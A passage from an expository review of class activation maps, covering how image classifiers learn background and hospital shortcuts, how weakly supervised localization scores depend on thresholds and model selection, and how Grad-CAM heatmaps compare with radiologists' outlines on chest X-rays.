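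Lee, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation using Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested this remedy on the 20 classes of Pascal VOC. They searched OpenImages for pictures that contained none of these classes but for which a classifier gave one of them a probability of at least 0.5. A person removed any that did contain the object, which left 5,190 images. In each of these, something other than the object was enough for the classifier to predict its class. The collection can't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose only images on which the classifier made this mistake.

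Training a new classifier with these images labelled as containing none of the classes raised the mean IoU between its maps and the object masks only from 49.5 to 50.0. Also adding a penalty that pushed the features of the object photographs away from those of the background images raised it to 53.3. Precision, the share of the marked area that lies on an object, rose from 61.9% to 66.5%, so the maps spread less into the background. With this penalty, even one background image per class raised the mean IoU by about two points, although the result varied a lot between runs.

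The small gain from labels alone suggests that the remedy is harder than the duck calculation implies. Extra images change the probabilities, but the network may still fail to learn features that separate rails from trains. The maps improved most for trains, aeroplanes, boats, birds and horses. These all have typical backgrounds, which supports the view that the maps had previously included those backgrounds. Maps of dining tables got worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that the masks are at fault, since many wrongly include the plates and food on the table.

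Classifiers can also focus on the background when the object has no clear outline. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation via Cross-architecture Consistency Regularization* (2025) reports a smoke classifier that was highly accurate but focused on the surroundings instead of the smoke.

### Doctors, nurses and hospitals

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a shortcut in a VGG-16 they had trained to tell doctors from nurses. The training photographs came from an image search in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network did well on similar photographs but poorly on a gender-balanced test set, where it labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The maps fell on people's faces and hair. When the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping the number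 of images per class the same, the network did better on the balanced test set and its maps moved to more relevant regions.

If the two classes were the same size, a classifier that used only gender would get about 86% of the original photographs right, but only half of a set balanced by gender. The maps helped explain the drop in accuracy, but the maps alone couldn't show that gender was the cue, because a face also shows age and expression. The evidence for gender came from the pattern of errors and the proportions in the training data. The cue was also on the person, so a test of whether the map fell on the doctor would have counted these maps as successes.

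In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that the hospital system a chest X-ray came from could serve as a shortcut for detecting pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.861, where AUC is the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia ranks above a random one without it. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

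To test whether the networks used the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues trained them on sets with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% but different rates at the two hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did on images from other hospitals. This is strong evidence that the networks relied on signs of which hospital an image came from, and it doesn't depend on any activation map.

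The maps in the study came from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken. It was correct for over 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. Its maps were often brightest in the corners, where technicians place a metal token to mark the patient's left or right side. This shows that a network could use the token as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, but not that the pneumonia networks did so.

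The hospital network could also identify the hospital without the token. In 100 X-rays from NIH, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells per X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with a probability of at least 95%. Some of those cells may have responded to a token outside the square they cover on the map, since their receptive fields are wide. But if the others responded to traces of the scanner or the image processing, evidence of the hospital was all over the image, including the lungs.

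### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Selvaraju and colleagues could interpret their maps because gender was an obvious thing to suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. The models' tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays and naming dog breeds.

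To confirm that a network relied on the planted cue, the researchers added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often its answer changed to the class linked to the cue. They classified a network as relying on the cue if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue. They then compared maps using SSIM, a measure of visual similarity.

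When an image contained the tag and the bone-age network relied on it, maps from four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag. But maps from a normal network, whose answers the tag hardly affected, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A bright tag in a map was therefore weak evidence that the network used the tag. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background.

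For images without the tag, maps from the two bone-age networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 under three of the methods and 0.75 under Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues count high values as a failure to warn the user, but on their own scale, 0.35 to 0.39 means the maps looked quite different. That difference is of little use to someone who has only one network and no normal one to compare it with.

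The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. For the network that relied on a shortcut, people who didn't know about possible shortcuts gave a median rating of 3 when they saw maps and 4 when they saw only the predictions. The maps made them more cautious but didn't lead them to reject the network. People who knew about the possible shortcuts also gave a median rating of 3 when they saw maps.

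All four methods in this study trace gradients back to the pixels, and none of them is Grad-CAM, so the study is only indirect evidence about class activation maps. Its general conclusion is also open to dispute. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations when the user doesn't know the shortcut, and concludes that some methods may be effective.

In a small experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a network learned that a white square in the corner meant "automobile". Grad-CAM's peak fell on the square in 100% of the images that had one, and on the same place in 92% of the images that didn't. For a pixel-gradient map, the figures were 96% and 56%. The textbook treats the 92% as a strength, because the map could alert someone to the shortcut even when the square is missing. But a corner without the square doesn't contain the cue the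 network learned, so the map could also mislead someone about the evidence in that picture.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to rely on a red patch in its training images of sheep and often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. It could not show that the missing patch caused the error, because a map of the test image can only highlight what is in that image. A method that traced the prediction back to influential training images revealed the patch.

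*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that shortcuts are harder to find when they are rare or change position. If a shortcut appears in 2% of images, someone who checks the maps for 20 random images has a 67% chance of seeing no image that contains it. Test accuracy may not reveal shortcuts either. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), test images often contain the same shortcuts as the training images, so a network that relies on them still scores well.

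One response is to analyse many maps together. The same reproducibility study describes SpRAy, a method that groups the maps of many images so that a person can look for unusual strategies. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) instead uses correlations to find regions linked to a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. This can help when people can't see the cue. For example, networks can identify sex and race from brain scans, but doctors generally can't say which features show them. Someone must still name the attribute in advance, so the method doesn't help with shortcuts that nobody suspects.

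### Cues inside the outline

A map that falls entirely on the duck doesn't rule out every shortcut. Each cell of a CAM is a weighted sum over channels, and the sum doesn't show which property of the image activated them. Suppose one network has a channel that responds to the shape of a duck's head, and another has a channel that responds to the green colour of a drake's head. If the two channels have the same values and weights, the maps are identical, but the second network may fail on a brown female duck and may respond to a green bottle.

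Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which classifiers relied on texture and skin tone, both of which are on the object or person. Whether such a cue counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Green feathers are part of a drake, but they are poor evidence if the classifier must recognize all ducks. The same is true of gender when a classifier must recognize doctors.

Cropping an image to the right region doesn't remove this problem. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* describes networks that learned to recognize the source of an X-ray even after the researchers had removed everything except the lungs. The networks may have used cues such as the patient's posture or the signature of a particular machine. A map centred on the lungs would look reassuring even if the network had used traces of the machine rather than signs of disease.

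### Changing the picture

The simplest way to test whether a classifier's output depends on the duck is to paint over the duck with more lake and see how the output changes. In the earlier example, this lowered the "duck" score from 5 to 4, and the classifier still labeled the image "duck". That result alone doesn't show whether the duck would be enough to produce the label without the lake, so the test also needs an image of the duck on another background and an image of that background without the duck.

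Suppose the scores for "goose" and "canoe" stay at 3 and 1, and the four pictures give these results:

| Picture | "Duck" score | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Duck on a lake | 5 | Duck |
| Lake without the duck | 4 | Duck |
| Duck on grass | 4 | Duck |
| Grass without the duck | 1 | Goose |

Removing the duck lowers the score by one point in the lake picture but by three in the grass picture. The classifier can recognize the duck, but doesn't need to when the lake is there. A map of the lake picture might be bright on both the duck and the lake, but it couldn't show that either one was enough on its own.

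*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) automates a similar procedure to make training images. It separates objects from their backgrounds, fills the holes left behind and recombines the parts at random, so that the background no longer predicts the label. Such images could also test an existing classifier, but the edits need checking, because a crude outline or a badly filled hole could itself affect the score.

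DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, swapped the left-right markers between X-rays with and without COVID-19. A marker that was more common in positive images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the opposite swap lowered them. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size. This had significantly less effect, so editing the image did not by itself explain the change in the odds. Their saliency maps had also often highlighted the shoulders, and moving the collarbone area to the top edge of an X-ray raised the predicted odds too.

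This study used the maps to find places that might matter and the edits to test whether they did. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* (2026) applies the same principle inside a trained network by intervening on the regions its maps identify and checking whether performance changes.

Cues inside the outline need a different kind of edit. Recolouring the drake's head while keeping its shape would test whether the classifier depends on colour, and replacing the texture of its feathers would test whether it depends on texture. For the doctor and nurse classifier, one could change only a person's hair. These edits only test for cues that someone has thought of, and might miss others, such as the signature of an X-ray machine, so it also helps to test the classifier on images from a new source.

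A shortcut can still work on images from a new source. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that detected the tube could work well at every hospital that uses this treatment, and its map would highlight the chest. But it could miss emergency department patients who didn't yet have a tube.

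## How agreement with the true object is scored

A box drawn from a class activation map can match the true box for reasons that have little to do with the classifier. The object may be in the middle of the photograph, where almost any large box would overlap it, or a researcher may have picked the threshold that best fitted the annotated boxes. The more these factors contribute to a good score, the weaker the evidence that the classifier found the object.

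### From a map to a box

Scoring a map against a true box usually takes four steps:

1. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and rescale its values, because the highest value varies greatly between images.
2. Keep the pixels whose rescaled value reaches a threshold.
3. Draw the smallest upright box around the largest connected group of these pixels.
4. Compute the box's IoU with the true box, and count a success if it is at least 0.5.

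Researchers rescale maps in two ways. Max normalization divides every value by the highest one. Min-max normalization first subtracts the lowest value, so every map runs from 0 to 1. If the regions of a map have the values −2, 1 and 8, max normalization gives −0.25, 0.125 and 1, while min-max normalization gives 0, 0.3 and 1. With a threshold of 0.2, the second region counts as part of the object only under min-max normalization.

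Early papers on weakly supervised object localization (WSOL) set the threshold on the map differently. According to Choe and colleagues, the original CAM paper used 0.2 and the CutMix paper 0.15. The ADL paper doesn't discuss its threshold, and its code uses one that depends on the network. The Hide-and-Seek paper chose its threshold after looking at a few example images.

A fixed threshold can make a flatter map score higher than a peaked one even when both contain the same information. The earlier duck has a 160×100-pixel box in a 224×224 image. Its map is 1 on a 40×40 square around the head, 0.16 on the rest of the box and 0.01 on the water. A threshold of 0.2 keeps only the head, so the IoU is 0.1. If every value is replaced with its square root, the head stays at 1, the rest of the box rises to 0.4 and the water to 0.1, and the same threshold gives a perfect box. The square root adds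 no information, and a threshold of 0.1 would have given the same perfect box on the original map.

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, the conference version of the study by Choe, Oh and colleagues, gives a real example from one photograph of a duck. The best threshold was 0.15 for CAM, 0.25 for Hide-and-Seek and 0.35 for ACoL. Both later methods spread the map over more of the duck's body than CAM did. At these thresholds, Hide-and-Seek's box had an IoU of 0.86 and CAM's had 0.73, but ACoL's had only 0.66.

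### What the common measures count

Top-1 localization requires both a correct first guess and an acceptable box, so it mixes the ability to name objects with the ability to locate them. If two networks draw acceptable boxes in 60% of images, but one names 70% of objects correctly and the other 80%, their top-1 localization scores will be about 42% and 48%, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated.

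Mixing classification with localization in one score can reverse a ranking. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) lists published results for PSOL and for SCM, a method based on a vision transformer. On CUB, PSOL has higher top-1 localization (80.9% against 76.4%), but SCM produces more good boxes (96.6% against 91.8%). The same reversal occurs on ImageNet. Top-1 localization is still used, for instance in Cai and Abhayaratne's 2025 comparison of Region-CAM with LayerCAM.

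The usual alternative is to score the correct class's map, whatever the classifier answered. This isolates localization, but an image can then count as a success even though the scored map doesn't explain the classifier's answer. This happens, for example, when the classifier calls a duck a goose but its "duck" map falls on the duck.

Choe and colleagues score maps in this way and also remove the fixed threshold. For a threshold τ and a required IoU of δ, let BoxAcc(τ, δ) be the share of images with a good enough box. Their measure is

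MaxBoxAccV2 = average over δ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 of max_τ BoxAcc(τ, δ).

An earlier version, MaxBoxAcc, uses only δ = 0.5 and the box around the largest bright area. MaxBoxAccV2 draws a box around every connected bright area and keeps the one that fits best. Taking the best threshold gives the two duck maps in the example the same score. But all images share that threshold, so a method still loses points if its maps need different thresholds for different images.

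MaxBoxAccV2 doesn't penalize extra boxes. *CLARiTy* (2025), a paper on locating disease in chest X-rays, notes that returning more boxes can inflate localization accuracy, so it also reports the number of unmatched boxes. Scoring with boxes can also penalize a precise map. Sabaghi and Oramas found that when a branch crossed a bird, their map left out the branch and split into pieces, each with a box that was too small. Drawing one box around all the pieces raised the share of acceptable boxes on CUB by 0.7 points.

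Pixel average precision (PxAP) avoids boxes by comparing the map with a mask. At each threshold, precision is the share of marked pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the map marks. As the threshold falls, recall rises, and PxAP adds up the precision at each step, weighted by the increase in recall:

PxAP = Σ_l precision(τ_l) × [recall(τ_l) − recall(τ_{l−1})].

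For example, a map might give four pixels the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, where the first and third pixels belong to the object. As the threshold falls, the first pixel brings recall to 0.5 at a precision of 1, the second adds no recall, and the third brings recall to 1 at a precision of 2/3. The pixel average precision (PxAP) is therefore 0.5×1 + 0.5×2/3, or about 0.83. A uniform map would score 0.5, the object's share of the pixels, so a score well above zero doesn't by itself mean that a map contains any information about where the object is.

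### Six later methods under equal conditions

Between 2016 and 2019, the best published top-1 localization on CUB rose from 49.4% for CAM to 62.3% for ADL, and on ImageNet from 43.6% to 48.7%. Choe and colleagues suspected that much of this improvement came from differences in thresholds, classifiers and the use of annotated images, so they retested the methods under the same conditions.

They compared CAM with Hide-and-Seek, ACoL, SPG, ADL, CutMix and GC-Net, which predicts a shape such as a rectangle or an ellipse instead of a map. They trained VGG, Inception v3 and ResNet-50 with each method on ImageNet, CUB and OpenImages, but ran GC-Net only on ImageNet. For each combination of method, network and dataset, they tried 30 random choices of training settings, such as the learning rate and the size of the erased area.

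The researchers then picked the best of the 30 using a fixed set of annotated images, separate from the test images, with 10 per class for ImageNet, 5 for CUB and 25 for OpenImages. Batch sizes and training length were the same for every method, and the whole search took about 9,000 GPU hours.

Two baselines serve as comparisons. The centre baseline uses a fixed blob, and the few-shot model is a network trained directly on the annotated images that the other methods used only to choose settings. The table gives MaxBoxAccV2 for ImageNet and PxAP, averaged over classes, for the other two datasets. Each score is a mean over the three networks, and entries with a plus or minus sign are differences from CAM.

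| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| Hide-and-Seek | +0.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −1.2 | −5.5 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| SPG | −0.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| ADL | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| GC-Net | −9.9 | – | – | – |
| Few-shot model | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |
| Centre baseline | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |

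No later method beat CAM on average, though the exact order depends on details of the procedure. With max normalization instead of min-max, CutMix led CAM by 0.2 points. In the conference version, which used the checkpoint that located objects best in the annotated images instead of the last one, Hide-and-Seek led by 0.2 and CutMix by 0.1. These leads are much smaller than the changes in a method's gap from CAM between networks. On CUB, for example, Hide-and-Seek scored 4.9 points below CAM with Inception v3 and 3.5 points above it with ResNet-50.

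Equal conditions may not suit every method equally. ADL's published top-1 localization accuracy on CUB with VGG was 52.4%, but Choe and colleagues reached only 39.2% and attribute the gap to their shorter training. The re-evaluation is strong evidence that the published gains were unreliable, but weaker evidence that none of these methods can improve on CAM.

### Better classifiers with worse boxes

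In the same experiment, localization was only loosely related to classification. On CUB, CAM located birds best with VGG (75.4) and worst with ResNet-50 (66.6), but VGG classified 50.1% of the birds correctly and ResNet-50 71.5%. Hide-and-Seek raised classification accuracy by 2.8 points on average while lowering the localization score. Some of the published gains in top-1 localization may therefore have come from better classification. The researchers chose the settings for localization, so these aren't the best classifiers each method could produce, but the results still rule out using classification accuracy as a measure of localization.

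The few-shot model's lead is a practical objection to WSOL, because anyone who has annotated images to choose settings can usually get better boxes by training on them. On CUB, a ResNet-50 reached 80.9 with one annotated photograph per species, since every photograph shows a bird and 200 of them are enough for the network to learn what birds look like. The lead depends on the network, though, and with VGG it was only 0.8 to 1.6 points over CAM on the three datasets.

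Without annotated images, researchers must choose training settings blindly. Choe and colleagues simulated this by averaging CAM's MaxBoxAccV2 on CUB over random settings. For ResNet-50, the average was 45.0, well below the centre baseline's 54.4. In the conference version of their paper, 66% of the random settings they tried on CUB, across all methods, did worse than the centre baseline.

This probably exaggerates the problem for CAM. The researchers drew learning rates from a range that included rates so low that the network barely trains and rates so high that training always fails. Even without bounding boxes, a sensible researcher would reject settings that produced a poor classifier. Still, the comparison shows that a network can learn from bird labels and produce maps that locate birds less accurately than a blob drawn without using the image.

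### The same classifiers with different maps

Choe and colleagues also drew maps from gradients with respect to the pixels, using the classifiers they had trained on OpenImages. The best of these methods was integrated gradients, which averages the gradients over progressively darker copies of the image, down to black. It reached a mean PxAP of 57.5, compared with 60.5 for CAM. Plain pixel gradients scored 54.8 and Guided Backpropagation 54.2. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored about 45, below the centre baseline's 46.7.

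CAM's lead over integrated gradients was 6.3 points with Inception v3 but only 0.6 with VGG. The pixel maps also needed heavy blurring to score this well, because raw gradients are scattered and noisy. Blurring spreads isolated points into a blob, which raises agreement with a solid mask even if the classifier did not use everything under it.

Every row of this comparison used the same classifiers, so the range of about 15 points came entirely from how the researchers drew the maps. CAM's higher score makes it the better choice for finding objects, but doesn't show that it describes the classifier more faithfully, because a more faithful map can overlap less with the object.

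### Choosing a model and a threshold without boxes

Choe and colleagues' protocol still uses true boxes twice, once to choose the training settings and once to find the best threshold on the test images. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) object in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that someone with only image-level labels could do neither. They tested CAM and seven later methods with a much larger search, using at least 180 combinations of settings for each.

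Murtaza and colleagues found that localization and classification often peak at different times during training. On CUB, CAM's localization improved for the first few passes through the training data, then declined, while classification accuracy peaked towards the end. Choosing the most accurate classifier therefore means missing the best maps. This pattern fits the explanation that training on species makes the network rely on the few parts that differ between birds, but the researchers didn't test this.

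Choe and colleagues regarded early peaks as noise and recommended using the final checkpoint. Murtaza and colleagues' results suggest the peaks are at least partly real. When they chose both the model and the threshold on separate annotated images, CAM still scored 69.2% on the CUB test images. Choosing the model by classification accuracy gave 67.0%, even with the threshold that worked best on the test images.

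The table shows what happened to CAM with ResNet-50 when less information about boxes was available. The scores are percentages on MaxBoxAcc.

| Basis for choosing the model | Basis for choosing the threshold | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| True boxes | True boxes of the test images | 70.4 | 64.1 |
| Classification accuracy | True boxes of the test images | 67.0 | 61.5 |
| Classification accuracy | Otsu's method | 33.0 | 46.3 |

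Most of the drop in score came from setting the threshold without boxes. On CUB, the score fell by 3.4 points when the researchers stopped using boxes to choose the model, and by another 34 when they also stopped using them to set the threshold. On ImageNet, the drops were 2.6 and 15.2 points. For these scores, the researchers also compared training settings on the test images. When they used validation images for that too, the CUB score without boxes for either step fell to 29.4%.

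Otsu's method chooses a threshold for each map by splitting the pixels into two groups so that values vary as little as possible within each group. In the peaked duck map from the earlier example, this separates the head from everything else, because the rest of the duck is closer in value to the water than to the head. In the flatter version, it separates the whole duck from the water. An automatic threshold can therefore be as sensitive as a fixed one to how a map's values are distributed.

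The relative effects of model selection and thresholding differ for other methods. On CUB, the score of SAT, a transformer-based method from 2023, fell from 92.1% to 79.7% when the model was selected by classification accuracy, and to 69.6% when Otsu's threshold was also used. On ImageNet, Otsu's threshold lowered SAT's score by less than half a percentage point.

The larger search also qualifies the earlier finding that nothing beat CAM. With ResNet-50 and true boxes, Hide-and-Seek, ACoL and ADL scored 75.9%, 74.6% and 76.6% on CUB, each four to six points above CAM. On ImageNet they scored 63.8%, 62.9% and 65.1%, close to CAM's 64.1%. The erasing methods may therefore help with birds when carefully tuned, but there is little sign that they help with everyday objects.

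### Boxes made by other models

To replace the true boxes, Murtaza and colleagues generated "pseudo-boxes" for the validation images in three ways:

- A region proposal network (RPN), trained on boxes from other datasets, suggests areas likely to contain an object of any kind.
- CLIP produces a map for the class label, which Otsu's method turns into a box.
- Selective Search merges similar neighbouring areas of the picture and needs no training.

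For the RPN and Selective Search, the researchers kept proposals that contained the peak of a trained classifier's CAM, then chose the one with the highest classifier score. They used the pseudo-boxes to choose the model and the threshold, and applied that one threshold to all test images.

| Source of validation boxes | Mean IoU with true boxes, CUB | CAM's score, CUB | CAM's score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
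| People | – | 69.2 | 63.9 |
| RPN | 71.2 | 68.9 | 62.9 |
| CLIP | 68.8 | 68.0 | 63.9 |
| Selective Search | 40.0 | 22.8 | 45.9 |

Boxes from the RPN and CLIP worked nearly as well as hand-drawn ones. Selective Search failed, mainly because its poor boxes led to a poor threshold. When Selective Search boxes were used only to choose the model, CAM scored 61.2% on CUB. Murtaza and colleagues (2025) report that the approach also works on medical images.

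The remedy makes the comparison of WSOL methods more realistic, but it still relies on outside information, from the boxes that trained the RPN or the captions that trained CLIP. The RPN's pseudo-boxes were more accurate than the boxes CAM produced after this tuning, so anyone who only wants boxes could use the RPN's instead. The pseudo-boxes had a mean IoU of 71.2% with the true boxes on CUB's validation images, while CAM's mean IoU on the test images was 56.7% even when it was tuned with true boxes.

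Murtaza and colleagues also recommend reporting the mean IoU. With a threshold of 0.5, a box with an IoU of 0.501 counts the same as a perfect one, and a box with 0.499 counts the same as a complete miss. SAT's mean IoU on CUB was 73.7%, so the task is further from solved than its score of 92.1% suggests. On ImageNet, the best of their methods improved on CAM by only about six points in MaxBoxAcc and five in mean IoU.

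### Results from 2026

Choe and colleagues' protocol is still in use. For example, *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) uses their code and MaxBoxAccV2 to score maps on CUB. The highest scores now come from methods that rely on large pre-trained models. Sabaghi and Oramas's TriLite uses unchanged features from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on 142 million unlabelled images. A small added module, trained on image-level labels, divides each image into foreground, background and ambiguous areas.

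TriLite draws acceptable boxes for 98.5% of images on CUB and 77.9% on ImageNet, and its PxAP on OpenImages is 73.3, compared with 58.0 for CAM. Much of this performance comes from the pre-training. With a transformer trained on ImageNet's labels instead, the same method scored 95.1% on CUB and 71.7% on ImageNet. The localization module is separate from the classifier, and its maps don't change with the class. TriLite therefore shows how well pre-trained features can separate objects from backgrounds, but its maps give little evidence of why its classifier chose a particular label.

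Ordinary Grad-CAM does much worse. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three networks on CUB and scored their maps for the predicted class. The last column shows MaxBoxAccV2 in percent.

| Network | Classification accuracy | Grad-CAM's score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.9% | 58.4 |
| Swin-T, a transformer | 78.6% | 28.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 81.2% | 29.1 |

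The two better classifiers scored far below the 54.4 that Choe and colleagues reported for the centre baseline, and the ResNet scored only four points above it. The low scores may reflect how Liang and colleagues trained the networks or drew the maps, so they don't mean that the better classifiers ignored the birds. Yasuki and Taki's plain CAMs from ConvNeXt networks had covered whole birds.

The ResNet's maps also score very differently depending on the claim tested. Their peaks fell inside the bird's box in 96.6% of images, and on average 79% of their total brightness lay inside it. They are excellent evidence of the bird's position, but they match its outline only slightly better than a blob would.

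Liang and colleagues then added boxes to the training of classifiers. In one version, a penalty trained a small filter on the feature map to let through only features inside the box, which raised the Grad-CAM score from 58.4 to 71.5. When they gave each image the box of another image, the score still rose to 61.9. About a quarter of the improvement therefore came from boxes that were wrong for the image but had typical sizes and positions. Training the map directly on the correct boxes raised the score to 76.9 but lowered classification accuracy by about one point.

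### What the classifier contributes to a score

On each of Choe and colleagues' three datasets, the centre baseline reaches between 77% and 79% of CAM's score without using the image. CAM leads by 13.5 points on ImageNet, 14.9 on CUB and 13.8 on OpenImages, and position alone can't explain that lead. The lead may understate the classifier's contribution, because the baseline also succeeds on centred objects that the classifier did find. Scoring only the images where the baseline fails would separate the classifier's contribution from the effect of position, and images with objects in varied places come close to that. In Oquab and colleagues' test of peaks on the cluttered COCO dataset, the network scored more than twice as high as the centre guess.

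Localization seems to be much easier on centred photographs than on chest X-rays. On a pneumonia dataset, Liang and colleagues' ordinary classifier had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.985, but Grad-CAM's MaxBoxAccV2 on the diseased images was 20.0, compared with 75.7 on photographs of dogs. The diseased areas are also irregular, and many X-rays have more than one, so centring may not explain the whole gap. Whatever the cause, a localization score from photographs of animals is a poor guide to how a map will perform on X-rays.

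The choice of threshold can matter more than what the classifier learned. For CAM on CUB, the best threshold scored 34 points higher than Otsu's, a difference more than twice CAM's lead over the blob. Finding the best threshold required annotated boxes, although a single value was enough for the whole dataset. Using annotated images to choose the model added about three points for CAM and 12 for SAT.

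The position of the peak doesn't depend on a threshold, so evidence based on it is less exposed to these problems. In Murtaza and colleagues' tests, the peak of a trained classifier's CAM fell inside the true box in 98% of CUB's test images and 89% of ImageNet's. Centred objects make this test easier too, but it doesn't require fitting a box to the annotations.

Even a score free of all these influences would measure only where the map falls. Liang and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs in pictures where the background correlated with the species, and used the animals' true locations to focus the maps. The version that trained the map directly reached a MaxBoxAccV2 of 50.3. But it did little better than guessing when the animals were shown without their backgrounds, and swapping the backgrounds changed about three-quarters of its answers.

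## What happens when people rely on the maps

Someone who uses a class activation map rarely has an annotated box to compare it with. A radiologist, for example, may have to decide whether to believe a classifier's diagnosis by looking at the X-ray and a heatmap. If the bright area lies on a lesion, the radiologist may naturally conclude that the classifier found the lesion and that its diagnosis is therefore right.

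### Heatmaps as evidence in radiology

In *CheXNet*, an early example, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a DenseNet-121 to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They measured agreement among the labels from the network and four radiologists on 420 test images. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.435, and the radiologists' average was 0.387. The paper also shows class activation maps for six patients and says that CheXNet "localizes pathologies it identifies", but it gives no localization score.

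CheXNet ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, and its pneumonia version has a single output. Its map therefore breaks the score down by location exactly, without the ambiguity that softmax causes. But an exact breakdown doesn't show that the network was responding to the disease. One of the six patients in the paper's figure had a collapsed lung and a chest tube, and the caption says the network detected the abnormal lung. The tube is also a good cue for a collapsed lung, and a 7×7 map may be too coarse to separate the two.

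Researchers still use such maps as evidence that a classifier relies on the right parts of an image. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applied seven explanation methods to X-rays with confirmed findings and concluded that the classifier relied on relevant anatomy instead of confounders. *PulmoX-Net* (2026) more cautiously calls its Grad-CAM maps coarse localization. Clinicians reviewed 100 of these maps, rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average, and judged that 95% at least partly matched the expected area. However, all 100 maps came from correctly classified images. Maps from misclassified images might have looked just as plausible, so the review can't show that a plausible map indicates a correct classification.

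### Comparisons with radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested how closely maps match what radiologists draw. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on X-rays from Stanford's public CheXpert dataset. To provide a human benchmark, three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Of the seven methods tested, Grad-CAM on an ensemble of DenseNet-121 networks generally did best. The main comparison covers only findings that the ensemble had correctly detected.

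Grad-CAM's overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6% lower than the human benchmark in the preprint and 24.0% lower in the published version. Its hit rate, the share of maps whose peak fell inside the outline, was 29.4% lower. The largest gap was for lung lesions, where its overlap was 76.2% lower. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its overlap was 56.1% higher than the benchmark. Radiologists may disagree about the edges of this diffuse finding, which would lower the benchmark. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly better than the radiologists' for any finding.

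The gap was widest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared several times in one X-ray. A coarse grid would produce this pattern, but Saporta and colleagues say they can't tell whether the network or the mapping method is responsible. *SHAMSUL* (2023) also reports that Grad-CAM marked much wider areas than experts did. Its best map for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, had an IoU of only 0.32 with the expert's outline.

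Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, added a comparison map made by averaging all the outlines in the training and validation data. They used this same map for every test image, regardless of the patient's X-ray. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to pixel average precision.

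| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of eight saliency methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI, the best of the eight | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on outlines or boxes | 0.404 | 0.596 |

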